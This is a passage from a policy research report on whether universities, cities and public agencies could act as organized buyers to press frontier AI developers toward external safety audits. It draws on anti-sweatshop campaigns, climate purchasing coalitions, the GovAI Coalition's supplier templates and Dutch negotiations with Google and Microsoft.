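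These are the consortium's own figures, but back pay is concrete, and workers could easily contradict a false claim about it. However, John Kline, a professor at Georgetown University, found that only the most flagrant abuses get much attention from those who enforce the codes (Nova and Kline (2018), in *Social Labeling and Supply Chain Reform*). Many universities assume that everything else is fine. Routine audits also covered few factories. In 2005, the Fair Labor Association's outside auditors visited one of the 20 Russell factories under its rules.

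Some victories also led to factory closures. At BJ&B, a cap factory in the Dominican Republic, campus pressure helped workers win a union contract with wages above the legal minimum. The brands then cut their orders, BJ&B's Korean owner moved production to non-union plants in Asia, and the factory closed in 2007. Nova, who wrote this part of the chapter, describes similar cases in Kenya and Thailand and blames the brands, which told factories to treat workers better while demanding lower prices. Losing an order hurt a factory immediately, while a factory that broke the code might never be caught. Nova had a program to promote, but the closures support the argument.

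### The program that asked for more

The consortium proposed that program, the Designated Suppliers Program, in 2005. Licensees would have to make university clothing in approved factories that paid a living wage and respected the right to organize, pay those factories enough to cover the cost, and commit to them long term. The required share of clothing would rise from 25% in the first year to 75% in the third, according to In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose*. Nova estimated that wages made up only 1–2% of a garment's retail price, so doubling them would raise the price by about 1–2%.

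Universities were slow to sign up. Only 11 of the 152 then in the consortium had clear policies on the program, The Badger Herald reported. The original plan required a union or similar body in every approved factory, and critics said this would shut out good factories whose workers had freely chosen not to have one. The DSP Working Group changed the rule in September 2006, according to its *Summary of Modifications to the Designated Suppliers Program* (2006). Administrators also worried about antitrust law and how the factories would be chosen, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown committee to discuss revisions to Designated Suppliers Program* (2006). The clothing industry opposed the program altogether.

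In January 2008 the consortium put the program on hold because the US Justice Department would not give it antitrust clearance, which came only in December 2011. By then the program had probably lost much of its momentum. Nova (2012), in *Model DSP Code of Conduct Language*, recommended that universities adopt the program but told them to decide separately and not to coordinate their dealings with licensees. Nova also admitted that approved factories would need enough orders to survive. The program therefore needed many universities to take part at once, but had to persuade each one separately. Some, such as Georgetown, continued to explore it, but it never became a general rule.

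In 2010 Knights Apparel, a large maker of college clothing, put the idea into practice by opening the Alta Gracia factory in the old BJ&B building. The factory paid about 130 workers several times the legal minimum wage, recognized their union and charged no more than well-known brands did for similar clothes. Its clothes sold well on campuses with active student supporters, but orders in the first year were too few to keep it busy. It had to close after more than a decade, and it paid its workers their full severance, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Alta Gracia Workers Have Received Their Severance, on Time and in Full*. Universities were evidently more willing to drop a company that broke the rules than to send business to one that went beyond them. A coalition that wants to reward the safest AI developer should expect the same difficulty.

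### Cities and European public bodies

Some US cities, states and school districts adopted "sweat-free" policies for the goods they buy. They are closer to AI customers than the universities were, because they spend money on the goods rather than earning it from them. But they can't join the universities' shared monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, which admits only colleges and universities and checks factories for governments case by case. In 2024 it earned just $111,292 from program services, which presumably include any paid checks for governments. This suggests that cities pay for few independent inspections, though the evidence is weak because a city could enforce its policy in some other way.

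European public bodies have organized better. Electronics Watch, founded in 2015 out of an EU-funded project by seven non-profits, monitors the factories that make computers and other equipment for public buyers. The buyers put its labor conditions into their contracts, and it investigates through local groups that know the workers. In its guidance, Electronics Watch (2017) argues for pooling because it can do this better and more cheaply than any single buyer could.

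Electronics Watch has grown from 15 affiliates (*Electronics Watch celebrates its 10 year anniversary!!*, 2025) to more than 1,500 in 14 countries (*Our 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Most of them seem to do little beyond joining. In 2024 only 40 public authorities took part in a working group or collective action, and monitoring covered 36 factories and 8 mines (Electronics Watch, 2025). These numbers measure activity and are weak evidence of whether conditions improved. Electronics Watch also points to the EU's €2.5 trillion a year of public procurement as leverage, but electronics is only a part of that, and most of the buyers have made no joint demand.

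Its most useful finding for AI may be that resellers supplied 62% of the factory data that affiliates received in 2024. Public bodies often buy computers from a dealer, much as they buy AI through a software company or reseller. A reseller with a contract at stake can apparently get information from the manufacturer and pass it on. It would be harder for a reseller to get an AI developer to accept an audit, but a request for documents might well work.

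### Does AI have what these campaigns had?

The anti-sweatshop campaigns succeeded when they had a visible brand to target, a monitor, a specific violation, a remedy the company could afford and alternative suppliers. Some of these conditions also exist for AI.

ChatGPT is at least as well known as Russell ever was, and many students use it every day. But Russell sweatshirts had the university's name on them, which made the university look responsible for how they were made. The most dangerous work at an AI developer may involve models that no university uses. Campaigners can say that the university's money helps pay for that work, but this is a weaker complaint.

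AI buyers do not appear to have a monitor that they fund and govern, and this is probably the largest gap. The consortium could meet Russell's workers without the company's permission. It could not see Russell's internal records, so it refused to accept the company's business explanation without them. An AI monitor could likewise talk to a developer's employees in private, but it could test an unreleased model only if the developer gave it access, so the contract would have to secure that access in advance.

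The violation in Honduras was easy to understand because Russell had closed a factory after its workers formed a union, and specific people had lost their jobs. The risk of a future catastrophe is less definite. Campaigners would have a clear violation to point to if a developer broke its own safety framework, and they might get one from a court case such as California's suit against OpenAI. The universities could act quickly over Russell because their codes were already in its licenses when the factory closed. That is a good reason to put safety clauses into AI contracts before anything goes wrong.

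Any frontier developer could afford an external audit, probably more easily than Russell could afford to reopen a factory. But Russell's promises mostly dealt with one country, whereas the Designated Suppliers Program would have changed how the whole college clothing business worked, and the industry fought it even though the estimated cost was small. A yearly audit falls somewhere between the two, so a developer might accept it as a manageable expense or resist it as the start of permanent outside control.

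Universities have few AI suppliers to choose from. Michigan could drop Russell and still have hundreds of licensees, so fans could buy a Michigan sweatshirt from another brand. A university that leaves OpenAI can go to Anthropic or Google, though it would have to move thousands of people to a new system. If all three refuse an audit, it may have no comparable alternative. OpenAI would also be in a stronger position than Russell was, because it would keep some of its campus users through personal accounts. Russell lost all its sales of Michigan sweatshirts when the license ended, since nobody can legally sell them without Michigan's permission.

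## What did climate campaigns win by organizing buyers?

Groups of climate-minded buyers have got a solar farm built, put several thousand electric vehicles into public fleets and signed more than 130 agreements to buy cleaner steel, cement and similar goods. This is good evidence of what organized buyers can do. But mayors, a business association and the US State Department started these efforts, so they are weak evidence that activists can organize buyers. The climate buyers also had an easier task than an AI coalition would, because they were mostly paying for a cleaner product, while an AI coalition would be asking developers to change conduct that customers never see.

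### Electric vehicles for cities

In January 2017 the mayors of Los Angeles, San Francisco, Seattle and Portland asked automakers whether they could supply up to 24,000 electric vehicles, and which models, when and at what price (Mulkern 2017, *Cities unite to seek ‘record breaking’ electric fleet*). By March the group had grown to 30 cities and the request to 114,000 vehicles, worth about $10 billion (Ausick 2017, *US Cities Want to Buy $10 Billion Worth of Electric Vehicles*). The request equaled 72% of the plug-in cars sold in the US the year before, according to Green Car Reports. The cities hoped to rebut the automakers' argument that there was no demand, and about 40 companies showed interest (Electrek, *U.S. cities’ massive electric vehicle order increases to 114,000 vehicles*).

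But it was only a request for information and committed nobody to buy. Gardner Business Media's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Offer to Buy 114,000 EVs* pointed out that no city had ordered anything and that some of the listed vehicles, such as electric fire engines, were not yet available.

Actual orders came through the Climate Mayors Electric Vehicle Purchasing Collaborative, which Los Angeles mayor Eric Garcetti launched in September 2018 with 19 cities and two counties (Electrification Coalition, 2018). The Electrification Coalition, a non-profit, advised fleet managers on which vehicles to replace. Sourcewell, a public purchasing cooperative, ran the tenders, so cities could order from an existing contract. In FAS's *Buying in Bulk*, two Electrification Coalition staff members recall cities that knew which electric car they wanted but could not buy it because the local dealer had not answered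 their tender.

The pledges were much smaller than the original request. By June 2019, 127 cities and 15 counties had promised to buy just over 2,100 electric vehicles by the end of 2020, according to Climate Mayors (2019). The program later grew to about 450 cities and counties, and its pledges peaked at a little over 6,000 vehicles. The organizers told FAS that members had bought "several thousand". Austin bought more than 130 and saved an average of $1,300 on each, according to the City of Austin.

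The highest pledge was about 5% of the 114,000 vehicles the cities had asked about. AI developers would have good reason to discount a coalition's early numbers in the same way. For example, a list of universities "interested in" safety conditions would tell them little about likely purchases unless it included contract dates and amounts.

It is hard to say whether the program changed what automakers built, because ordinary drivers were also buying more electric cars. Some cities still can't find suitable electric vehicles. In 2026 Longmont, Colorado, postponed a fleet target from 2025 to 2030, partly because suitable pickup trucks were scarce, according to the City of Longmont's *GoEV Resolution Targets*. New York City, which has a local law with a 2035 deadline, operates 5,825 electric vehicles, according to the department that manages its fleet (NYC DCAS, 2026). That is nearly as many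 as the whole collaborative had pledged at its peak. New York's fleet is unusually large, but the comparison suggests that legal requirements lead cities to buy more electric vehicles than voluntary pledges do.

One of the program's ideas would transfer to AI quite easily. The organizers helped cities write "EV first" policies, which require a fleet manager who wants a gasoline vehicle to justify it. A university could likewise make staff explain in writing why they want to buy from a developer that has had no external audit. Such a rule excludes no supplier, so it should be easier to adopt than a ban, but it is also easier to get around because a busy department can usually find a justification.

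### A solar farm for three Boston institutions

In 2016 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston Medical Center and the company behind a downtown parking garage agreed to buy the output of Summit Farms, a 60-megawatt solar farm in North Carolina. They used a power purchase agreement, a long contract to buy electricity from a particular plant. According to Chandler's *MIT to neutralize 17 percent of carbon emissions*, the contract fixes the price for 25 years, and MIT takes 73% of the power, the hospital 26% and the garage company 1%. The energy company Dominion owns the plant and paid to build it, and the guaranteed purchase made the financing possible.

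The partners expected to get 146 gigawatt-hours of solar power a year, and MIT's share equaled about 40% of its electricity use. They had looked at 41 projects, some much closer to Boston, and chose North Carolina partly because the grid there relied more on coal, so each unit of solar power would prevent more emissions.

A Better City, an association of Boston businesses and institutions, brought the three buyers together after a local commission offered a prize for renewable energy leadership. Activists did not organize this purchase, though student pressure may have helped produce climate plans like MIT's. The garage company's manager said it used too little electricity to sign such a contract alone without paying more. Small colleges would have the same problem with AI suppliers, and a large university with good lawyers could help them as MIT helped the garage.

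The arrangement also gave the buyers a stable electricity price, which they wanted anyway. Companies that sign such contracts often pay little extra for clean power, and may even pay less in regions with plenty of wind or sun, according to *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026). This must be part of why the contracts are so popular. US companies contracted for 27.3 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2025, about 455 times the size of Summit Farms, according to PV Tech's *US companies bought record amount of clean energy in 2025* (2026). An audit clause won't lower a university's software bill, so supporters have to argue for the clause on safety alone.

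### Promises to buy products that barely exist

The First Movers Coalition asked more of its members. They are mostly large companies, and they promise to buy low-carbon versions of goods such as steel, aluminum and cement before those versions are fully commercial. The State Department and the World Economic Forum launched the coalition at the UN climate conference in 2021, according to India Education Diary's *Launching the First Movers Coalition at the 2021 UN Climate Change Conference*. The World Economic Forum's *First Movers Coalition Impact Brief* (2026) covers seven sectors.

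A member that signs the steel pledge promises to make near-zero-emission steel at least 10% of its steel purchases by 2030. But the World Economic Forum (2024) makes all the pledges "subject to the availability of technology supply". This is a little circular, because the pledges are supposed to persuade manufacturers to build the plants, but members don't have to keep their pledges if nobody builds them.

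Two years after its launch, the coalition had grown from 35 members to 96, and they had signed 94 purchase agreements, according to the World Economic Forum, which then expected the coalition to cut emissions by 31 million tonnes. By the end of 2025 it had 101 members and more than 130 agreements, according to the Forum's brief. The members had pledged more than $19 billion of demand by 2030, which the Forum thought would cut emissions by 26 million tonnes. The agreements are a better sign than the pledges, since a manufacturer can show them to a lender, but we can't tell from their number how much steel or cement anyone has delivered.

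Announcements of new green steel projects fell from 15 in 2021 to two in 2025, according to Birch (2026) of the Stockholm Environment Institute. Reuters' *Steel industry sounds alarm over slow progress on green steel* (2026) reported in June that about half of the world's planned projects had been late. The coalition may have saved some projects from cancellation, but its demand was evidently not enough to keep the industry on schedule.

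Some large buyers are still signing deals for clean steel and cement. In November 2026 Meta followed Microsoft into deals with the Swedish steel company Stegra and the cement makers Sublime and Fortera, according to Heatmap's *Meta Joins the Clean Materials Race* (2026). Google, itself a frontier AI developer, intends to buy certificates from Stegra's mill, according to Canary Media's *Google backs Swedish green-steel project to tackle rising emissions*. The First Movers Coalition may have played no part in these deals. Certificates also let one company pay for the claim to clean steel while another receives the metal, which raises the question of what the payment changes.

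### New supply or a new label?

Climate researchers call this question additionality. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) defines it as whether buying the "renewable attributes" of power leads to new generation or only shifts credit for plants that would have existed anyway.

What climate campaigns won depends a lot on what buyers signed. A renewable energy certificate is a tradable claim to a quantity of clean power, and a company can buy one from a wind farm that has been running for years. A buyer can sign a long power purchase agreement before a project is built. *Paths to Scalable Carbon Neutrality for MIT* (2019) explains that an energy company can borrow from a bank against such an agreement, while certificates alone do not provide a large or steady enough income.

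Renewable energy certificates can make a company's emissions cuts look much larger than they are. A study of 115 companies with certified climate targets found that certificates accounted for most of the fall in their reported emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The real fall was closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*.

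*Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a US county's renewable capacity rose for each megawatt under long-term contract. The study matched more than 5,000 agreements to counties and followed the renewable capacity of 2,313 counties from 1990 to 2021. Its statistical model controls for lasting differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. It also adjusts for income, population density, unemployment, state renewable energy rules and competition from natural gas.

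An estimate of 1 would mean that a county gained only the contracted plant. The estimate was 1.57 for contracts signed by companies, universities and governments, so other renewable capacity grew alongside the contracted plants. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.1, which only just excludes 1. The estimate was 1.58 for solar power alone, while the estimate for wind was 1.10, which is too close to 1 to tell the difference.

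This is encouraging for solar contracts, but it leaves open the most important question, which is whether the plants would have been built without them. An estimate of 1 would be just as consistent with a plant that needed the contract as with one that Dominion or someone else would have built anyway. The researchers could not distinguish the two because they had no data on projects that failed to get funding. Sunny counties may also have attracted both contracts and other solar farms as panels became cheaper, without one causing the other. Backstrom and colleagues warn against concluding that any particular contract added capacity. The software company Salesforce funded the work through an unrestricted grant.

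The analytics firm REsurety examined 251 wind and solar projects and found that long corporate contracts reduced the risk of financial stress by 80–90%, compared with about 30% for certificates, according to Power Peak Digest's *Corporate buyers drive US clean energy growth, report finds*. The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA, 2025), which commissioned the study, has an obvious interest in the result. Still, one would expect a gap between contracts and certificates, given how banks lend.

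An AI coalition would have the same difficulty showing that it had caused a change. If a developer publishes an external audit that it had already planned, the universities that asked for one have changed no more than a company that buys certificates from an old wind farm. To argue that they had influenced the developer, they would want a record showing that it had refused or ignored requests for an audit before the coalition formed. Their case would be stronger if developers that sold little to the members did not start publishing audits at the same time.

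### Buying a substitute and changing a supplier

MIT's purchase could do some good without Dominion changing the rest of its business. Dominion built one solar farm, sold its output to buyers in the Boston area and could go on running its gas plants as before. As long as the farm would not have been built without the purchase, its power replaced power from dirtier plants.

Buyers can also adopt a clean substitute of this kind in small steps. Sixty megawatts of solar power cut emissions whether or not anyone else signs a contract, and a city benefits from each electric car it buys. A safety audit, by contrast, covers the whole developer, which has to either accept or refuse it. If ten universities ask for an audit and the developer refuses, they have achieved almost nothing directly, even if they were halfway to changing its mind.

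The seller's easiest response is also different. An AI developer could offer universities a specially tested "campus edition" of its chatbot and change nothing else. That would answer complaints about the chatbot but do little about severe risks from stronger models that no university has bought, so the condition has to cover all the developer's most capable models.

Safety conditions are also harder to check. A meter shows how much electricity a solar farm produces, and a city can count its cars, but a university can't tell from using a chatbot whether the developer ran its safety tests properly or ignored a bad result. In this respect, AI buyers are more like the universities that paid the Worker Rights Consortium to investigate distant factories.

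Solar power can push a coal plant off the grid for an hour, but a university that switches to a more careful AI developer does not stop the less careful one from training its next model. The switch also gives money to the new supplier, which may spend it on building more powerful AI. Someone who thinks all the frontier developers are dangerous, as Felix de Simone of PauseAI US does, could reasonably see this as no gain. Switching does little good by itself, so the case for it has to be that it puts pressure on both companies to behave better.

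### Promising to prefer the safest developer

The closest AI counterpart to the First Movers Coalition would be a promise about future purchases. A group of universities and cities might announce in 2027 that, from 2029, they will favor the developer with the best verified safety record. Like the steel buyers, they would offer to pay for something that hardly exists yet, in the hope that a supplier will produce it.

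They would first need someone to verify that developers met the conditions. Published safety ratings might be a start, but the verifier would need evidence from inside the companies, including about unreleased models, and no developer should control or fund the verifier. The criteria would also have to be public well before 2029, so that developers knew what to work towards. But the buyers could leave the exact tests to a named certifier, as animal groups did with chicken breeds.

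The preference must also be large enough to decide some contracts. Suppose a tender awards 20 of its 100 points for safety. Developer A gets 16 for safety and 66 for everything else, a total of 82, while developer B gets 6 and 74, a total of 80. A wins, although B has the better or cheaper product, so B has a reason to improve its safety. If safety counted for only 5 of the 100 points, the same performance would give A about 82 and B about 89, and B would win without having to improve.

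A promise like this is easier for a cautious institution to join than a pledge to buy from nobody without an audit, because the universities can still buy AI if every developer refuses the audit. The least bad developer also still gains something in that case. But the best of three poor records would win, so the buyers would also want a minimum standard, and they would have to decide what to do if nobody met it. An exception for cases where no suitable product is available, like the one in the steel pledge, would let members avoid that decision but would probably make the promise much weaker.

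Even a well-designed preference offers a developer less than MIT offered Dominion. MIT's 25-year contract paid for a specific plant, while a university can sensibly commit to an AI product for perhaps three years. The clothing precedent is also discouraging, because universities ordered too little from the Alta Gracia factory in its first year to keep it busy. Developers would have more reason to believe the buyers' promise if the buyers first applied the preference to a few contracts already up for renewal, much as the Climate Mayors program concentrated on vehicles that cities were going to replace within a year.

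## Do public agencies and universities already set joint terms for AI suppliers?

Public agencies and universities already set joint terms for AI suppliers, but not about severe risks. More than 900 public agencies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which publishes a questionnaire and contract clauses for AI suppliers. In the Netherlands, SURF, an IT cooperative set up by universities and research institutions, got Google and Microsoft to fix privacy problems in their products. Employees of the buyers, not activists, started both efforts, which deal with how products affect their users. There is good evidence that suppliers made concessions to SURF, but little that they did so for the GovAI Coalition.

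### How the GovAI Coalition grew

In 2023 the city of San José, California, asked companies about privacy and how their products used data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Other governments had met the same reluctance, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, so San José called a meeting in the first week of November. About 50 agencies came. By late January there were 140, according to *Government AI Coalition* (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024). The group published its first templates in March 2024. Two years later it had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

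In April 2026 San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. A $150,000 Packard Foundation grant is paying for the change, which was expected to take about nine months (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*). Board members will serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities, so a board vote presumably won't commit any city to buy or refuse anything.

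The new organization also plans to raise money from private sponsors. If AI suppliers became important sponsors of the GovAI Coalition, it might be slower to criticize them. By contrast, the Worker Rights Consortium, which investigates factories for universities, takes no money from companies.

### What the two documents contain

The AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about a single AI product. The supplier describes the product's purpose, the data used to train and test it, the type of model, how often the model changes, how well it performs and when it makes mistakes. Other questions cover bias, data protection, access for people with disabilities, and how the agency can report problems.

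The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has no question about severe risks. The closest item is a request for information about the supplier's "responsible AI strategy", which a developer could answer with a link to its safety framework. Another question covers independent studies, but only studies of bias, accuracy and unequal effects on different groups.

The second document, the vendor agreement, is a legal addendum that an agency can attach to a tender or contract. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions on subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The supplier must complete a FactSheet and keep it current. According to Polsky and Doty, it must also explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias. Johnson and colleagues add that the supplier must plan for incidents,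 fix them when they happen, and give the agency a way to monitor and audit performance.

No heading in the January 2024 draft mentions severe risks, and the audit covers the product the agency bought. A supplier could pass the audit while the developer of the underlying model ignored its own safety framework. Polsky and Doty describe a division of labor in which national governments lead on catastrophic risk and local governments deal with everyday uses of AI. An AI safety group would have to persuade city staff that this division leaves some work undone.

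It could at least do so from inside the coalition, since civil society groups may join and attend general and working-group meetings, although only government agencies can vote. A new FactSheet question about the underlying model's developer would be a much smaller request than a new contract clause.

### What suppliers disclose

The coalition's targets for March 2025 included 200 completed FactSheets in its registry and 100 agencies with policies or practices based on its templates. By October 2025, suppliers had submitted only 39 FactSheets to the registry. They may have given others directly to agencies, since *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also cites a figure of hundreds of suppliers using the form.

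Use of the vendor agreement is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have published a count of the contracts that include it. Most of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the items they cared about most. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* adapts the questionnaire. GovRAMP, a non-profit that helps governments check the security of cloud software, suggests that buyers request the coalition's template from suppliers. No frontier AI developer is known to have signed the agreement.

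Kuehnert and colleagues scored all 39 FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. Two researchers gave each answer one to three points for how much it disclosed. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

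The researchers also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Many suppliers treated the form as advertising, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that public records laws would expose their methods to competitors. This suggests that a safety coalition should separate what a developer publishes from what it shows an auditor in confidence.

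Suppliers that build on another company's model often could not answer questions about it because the developer had not given them the information. Some wanted the form to offer a standard list of models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". A question about severe risks would raise the same problem, because the supplier may know nothing about how the developer tests its models.

All nine supplier interviewees came from firms with no more than 200 staff, so the study is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond. A large developer needs any one city's business less, but it has more lawyers and technical writers and may already have published some of the answers.

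Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a test of quality, and they advise the coalition not to use the form alone to certify products. They volunteered in the coalition during the research, which makes their criticism more convincing. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete.

A form is also of little use if nobody can act on a bad answer. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues required an AI review before any purchase. When a supplier told the city's IT director that basic performance figures were proprietary, the director rejected the product. Reviewers in other cities had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

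### Purchases that bypass review

Johnson and colleagues found that cities mostly acquire AI without a formal tender, so these documents never apply to much of the AI in city offices. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) lists donations among the other ways AI enters public institutions without review.

AI purchases can be very small, and one city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. One IT official had little oversight of what departments bought below a certain price and often learned about it only afterwards. Johnson and colleagues list ChatGPT among the free tools that employees can start using with similarly little oversight, so frontier developers' products may be among the most likely to escape review.

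Cities also get AI through updates to software they already have. Several struggled to switch off new AI features in office software they depended on. One stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a meeting service is far easier to replace than an email and document system.

Three of the seven cities responded by setting up a separate AI review, outside the purchasing process, that can also cover free tools. One built its review into a central system that handled nearly all purchases, so staff were fairly confident it would catch any AI. Such a review would be a better place for a safety condition than a tender, at least for subscriptions. More cities have probably set up reviews since the interviews.

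### Can cities bargain together?

Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, argue that cities acting together can get things from AI suppliers that they can't get alone. They compare the GovAI Coalition to a union and say its members had trouble getting FactSheets on their own but did better once they asked as a group. State and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice as much as the federal government.

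Suppliers think they benefit too, because common terms are convenient and a place in the registry may help them win business. They attend the coalition's weekly meetings, where they aren't allowed to advertise and mostly listen, though they sometimes comment on proposed requirements.

The $1.3 trillion overstates the leverage, since it includes everything these governments buy. Sharma and Adler cite worldwide revenue of $693 million in 2023 from AI for "smart cities", less than a thousandth of that sum. The two figures cover different places and years, and the smaller one probably omits office chatbots, but it is closer to what an AI supplier could lose. The comparison with a union also fails on the main point, because members of the GovAI Coalition have not promised to stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms, which would be the equivalent of a strike. In the example of the ten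 universities, the coalition would be at the level of a common clause.

Sharma and Adler admit that much of their case is untested. A few large companies dominate AI, and they may refuse standards they consider too strict or expensive. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, which lists similar model clauses from the EU and Australia, also warns buyers that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail.

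*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) draws on Royall's experience leading a team in San Antonio, Texas, that ran nearly 30 pilots of new technology over seven years. Royall also chaired one of the coalition's first working groups. Some systems trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. When the team put responsible AI requirements into larger purchases, it quickly found that it "lacked market leverage". San Antonio is one of the largest cities in the US, so most others can expect to have even less leverage on their own.

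Besides leverage, the team lacked a standard to judge AI by. A city that buys water treatment chemicals can rely on published standards and accredited laboratories, but Royall found no such system for AI. The city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint. One privacy specialist could ask a supplier for an accuracy figure but didn't know what figure would be good enough. Staff like these could hardly judge whether a developer had tested properly for dangerous capabilities, so they would need someone else to judge it for them.

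Royall proposes putting agreed performance standards into cooperative purchasing contracts. The coalition has taken some steps toward this. Its procurement committee has been drafting contract templates and looking for products that cities might buy together. The coalition has since worked with a company called Pavilion to launch an AI Contract Hub, which offers templates and existing cooperative agreements. Royall also suggests a possible standard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers created to score AI developers on 100 indicators that include safety. Using it would make the developer's own conduct a factor in a city's purchase.

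Royall, Sharma and Adler all think cities need to act together, but Royall's experience suggests that cities must share contracts and tests as well as documents.

### State purchasing rules

States buy on a larger scale than most cities, and some have begun to ask about the models inside a product. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has a table for every underlying model, with its provider and version. If the supplier hasn't disclosed this, officials are to request it. They also record whether the supplier has tested the system against deliberately hostile inputs, shared the results, and fixed the problems it found. These tests cover product security, not catastrophic risk. But a state that knows who made the model can ask about that developer's safety framework.

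A 2023 executive order in California told several state agencies to reform procurement so that buyers consider AI's risks and get training. Polsky and Doty wrote in 2024 that the state's size could turn its requirements into national or global standards. That is plausible for a question that every supplier can answer once, but less plausible for a condition that a developer strongly opposes.

Most state contracts seem to have changed little so far. A June 2026 Federation of American Scientists publication found few transparency clauses in state contracts and recommended that states require fact sheets before awarding or renewing a contract. It put the median state AI contract at about $1 million, using 2023 data. It also found that some contracts last a decade or more, so a state that signs one without safety terms may wait a long time for another chance to add them.

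### A shared questionnaire for US universities

US universities used shared security questions for suppliers long before generative AI. The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) is a standard questionnaire that a supplier can complete once and give to many campuses. Version 4, released in 2025, added questions about AI. These questions cover the product's security and how it handles data, much like the rest of the questionnaire.

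Campus security offices already use HECVAT and suppliers expect it, so adding a few questions about the underlying model's developer would reach many universities without a new form or organization. But the questionnaire does not oblige a supplier to do anything, and a university can buy the product whatever the answers are.

### How Dutch schools changed Google's terms

SURF went beyond a questionnaire and negotiated with Google alongside SIVON, a similar cooperative for schools, over Google Workspace for Education, which includes email, documents and online classrooms. Workspace was not sold as an AI product, but the case shows how joint buyers can influence a frontier AI developer.

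The cooperatives began with evidence from a privacy assessment of Workspace, which the consultancy Privacy Company finished for two universities in June 2020. European privacy law requires such an assessment when the use of personal data could seriously harm people's rights. Privacy Company found ten high risks. For example, Google reserved the right to use data about each person's activity on the service for 17 purposes, and to change those purposes at any time.

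After a first round of negotiations, Google had dealt with only two of the ten risks by March 2021, according to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021). The cooperatives then asked the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice. It received their request on March 4, according to its *Advies* (2021). The central government's purchasing team had gone to the authority in February. The team could use a formal procedure for software not yet in use, but the schools could not because many of them already relied on Google, according to a paper of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer.

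On May 31 the authority warned schools and advised the two education ministers that schools should stop using Workspace before the new school year if the problems remained. About half of Dutch primary schools and a third of secondary schools used Workspace. By June 8 the ministers could tell parliament that Google had committed to meeting the requirements of European privacy law, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2021).

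Privacy Company's *Update DPIA Report Google Workspace for Education* (2021) recorded the result on August 2. Google agreed to use the data for three fixed purposes instead of 17, and only on the schools' behalf. It also promised to publish more about what it collected, build a tool for administrators to check this, and develop a version of its Chromebook laptops under similar terms. The changes applied to both the free and paid versions of Workspace.

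SIVON (2021) told schools that to benefit, each had to change its settings, accept the new terms and carry out its own assessment. Privacy Company's *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* (2024) later examined, for the central government, whether Google had taken the measures it agreed to in 2021. An AI safety clause would need a similar budget for checking compliance years after signing.

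The timing suggests that the regulator's warning prompted Google's public commitment. Nine months of evidence and negotiation had resolved two risks, and Google made the commitment within about a week of the warning. The central government was negotiating at the same time, so the schools and universities were not solely responsible for the result. The universities contributed few users, because only some faculties at four of the 14 used Workspace.

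That limits what we can learn from the case about AI safety. The schools could say that the law might soon forbid them to use the product, which gave them far more leverage than a mere preference for a safer supplier would have. A US university has no comparable legal duty to check how a developer tests for catastrophic risks. Google could also change how it treated Dutch schools' data without changing how it did research, while an external audit would examine the developer's most sensitive work.

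### Ten people and Microsoft

SURF's second case concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search an organization's documents and emails and draft text from them. In January 2024 SURF set up a team of ten to examine suppliers. Its slides, *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, contrast that team with Microsoft's 221,000 employees. That May SURF began coordinating a pilot at Eindhoven University of Technology and twenty other institutions, according to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*. Only fifty Eindhoven employees took part.

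In December 2024, SURF published an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot that found four high privacy risks, and it advised institutions not to give their users access (Erasmus Magazine, *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant*, 2025). A Microsoft chief technology officer promised to work on the concerns. By September 2025 the company had reduced all four risks, leaving two medium and nine low ones (Privacy Company, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, 2025). SURF still advised caution, and a reassessment in May 2026 left that advice unchanged. Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* presents this as confirmation that responsible use is possible, but Kimmijser works for Microsoft, and universities might describe the result less favorably.

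Microsoft has said the changes benefit all its commercial customers. If so, a few dozen Dutch institutions and their government improved a product for organizations that hadn't asked for the changes. Campaigners would hope that a safety condition also benefits customers beyond those who demand it.

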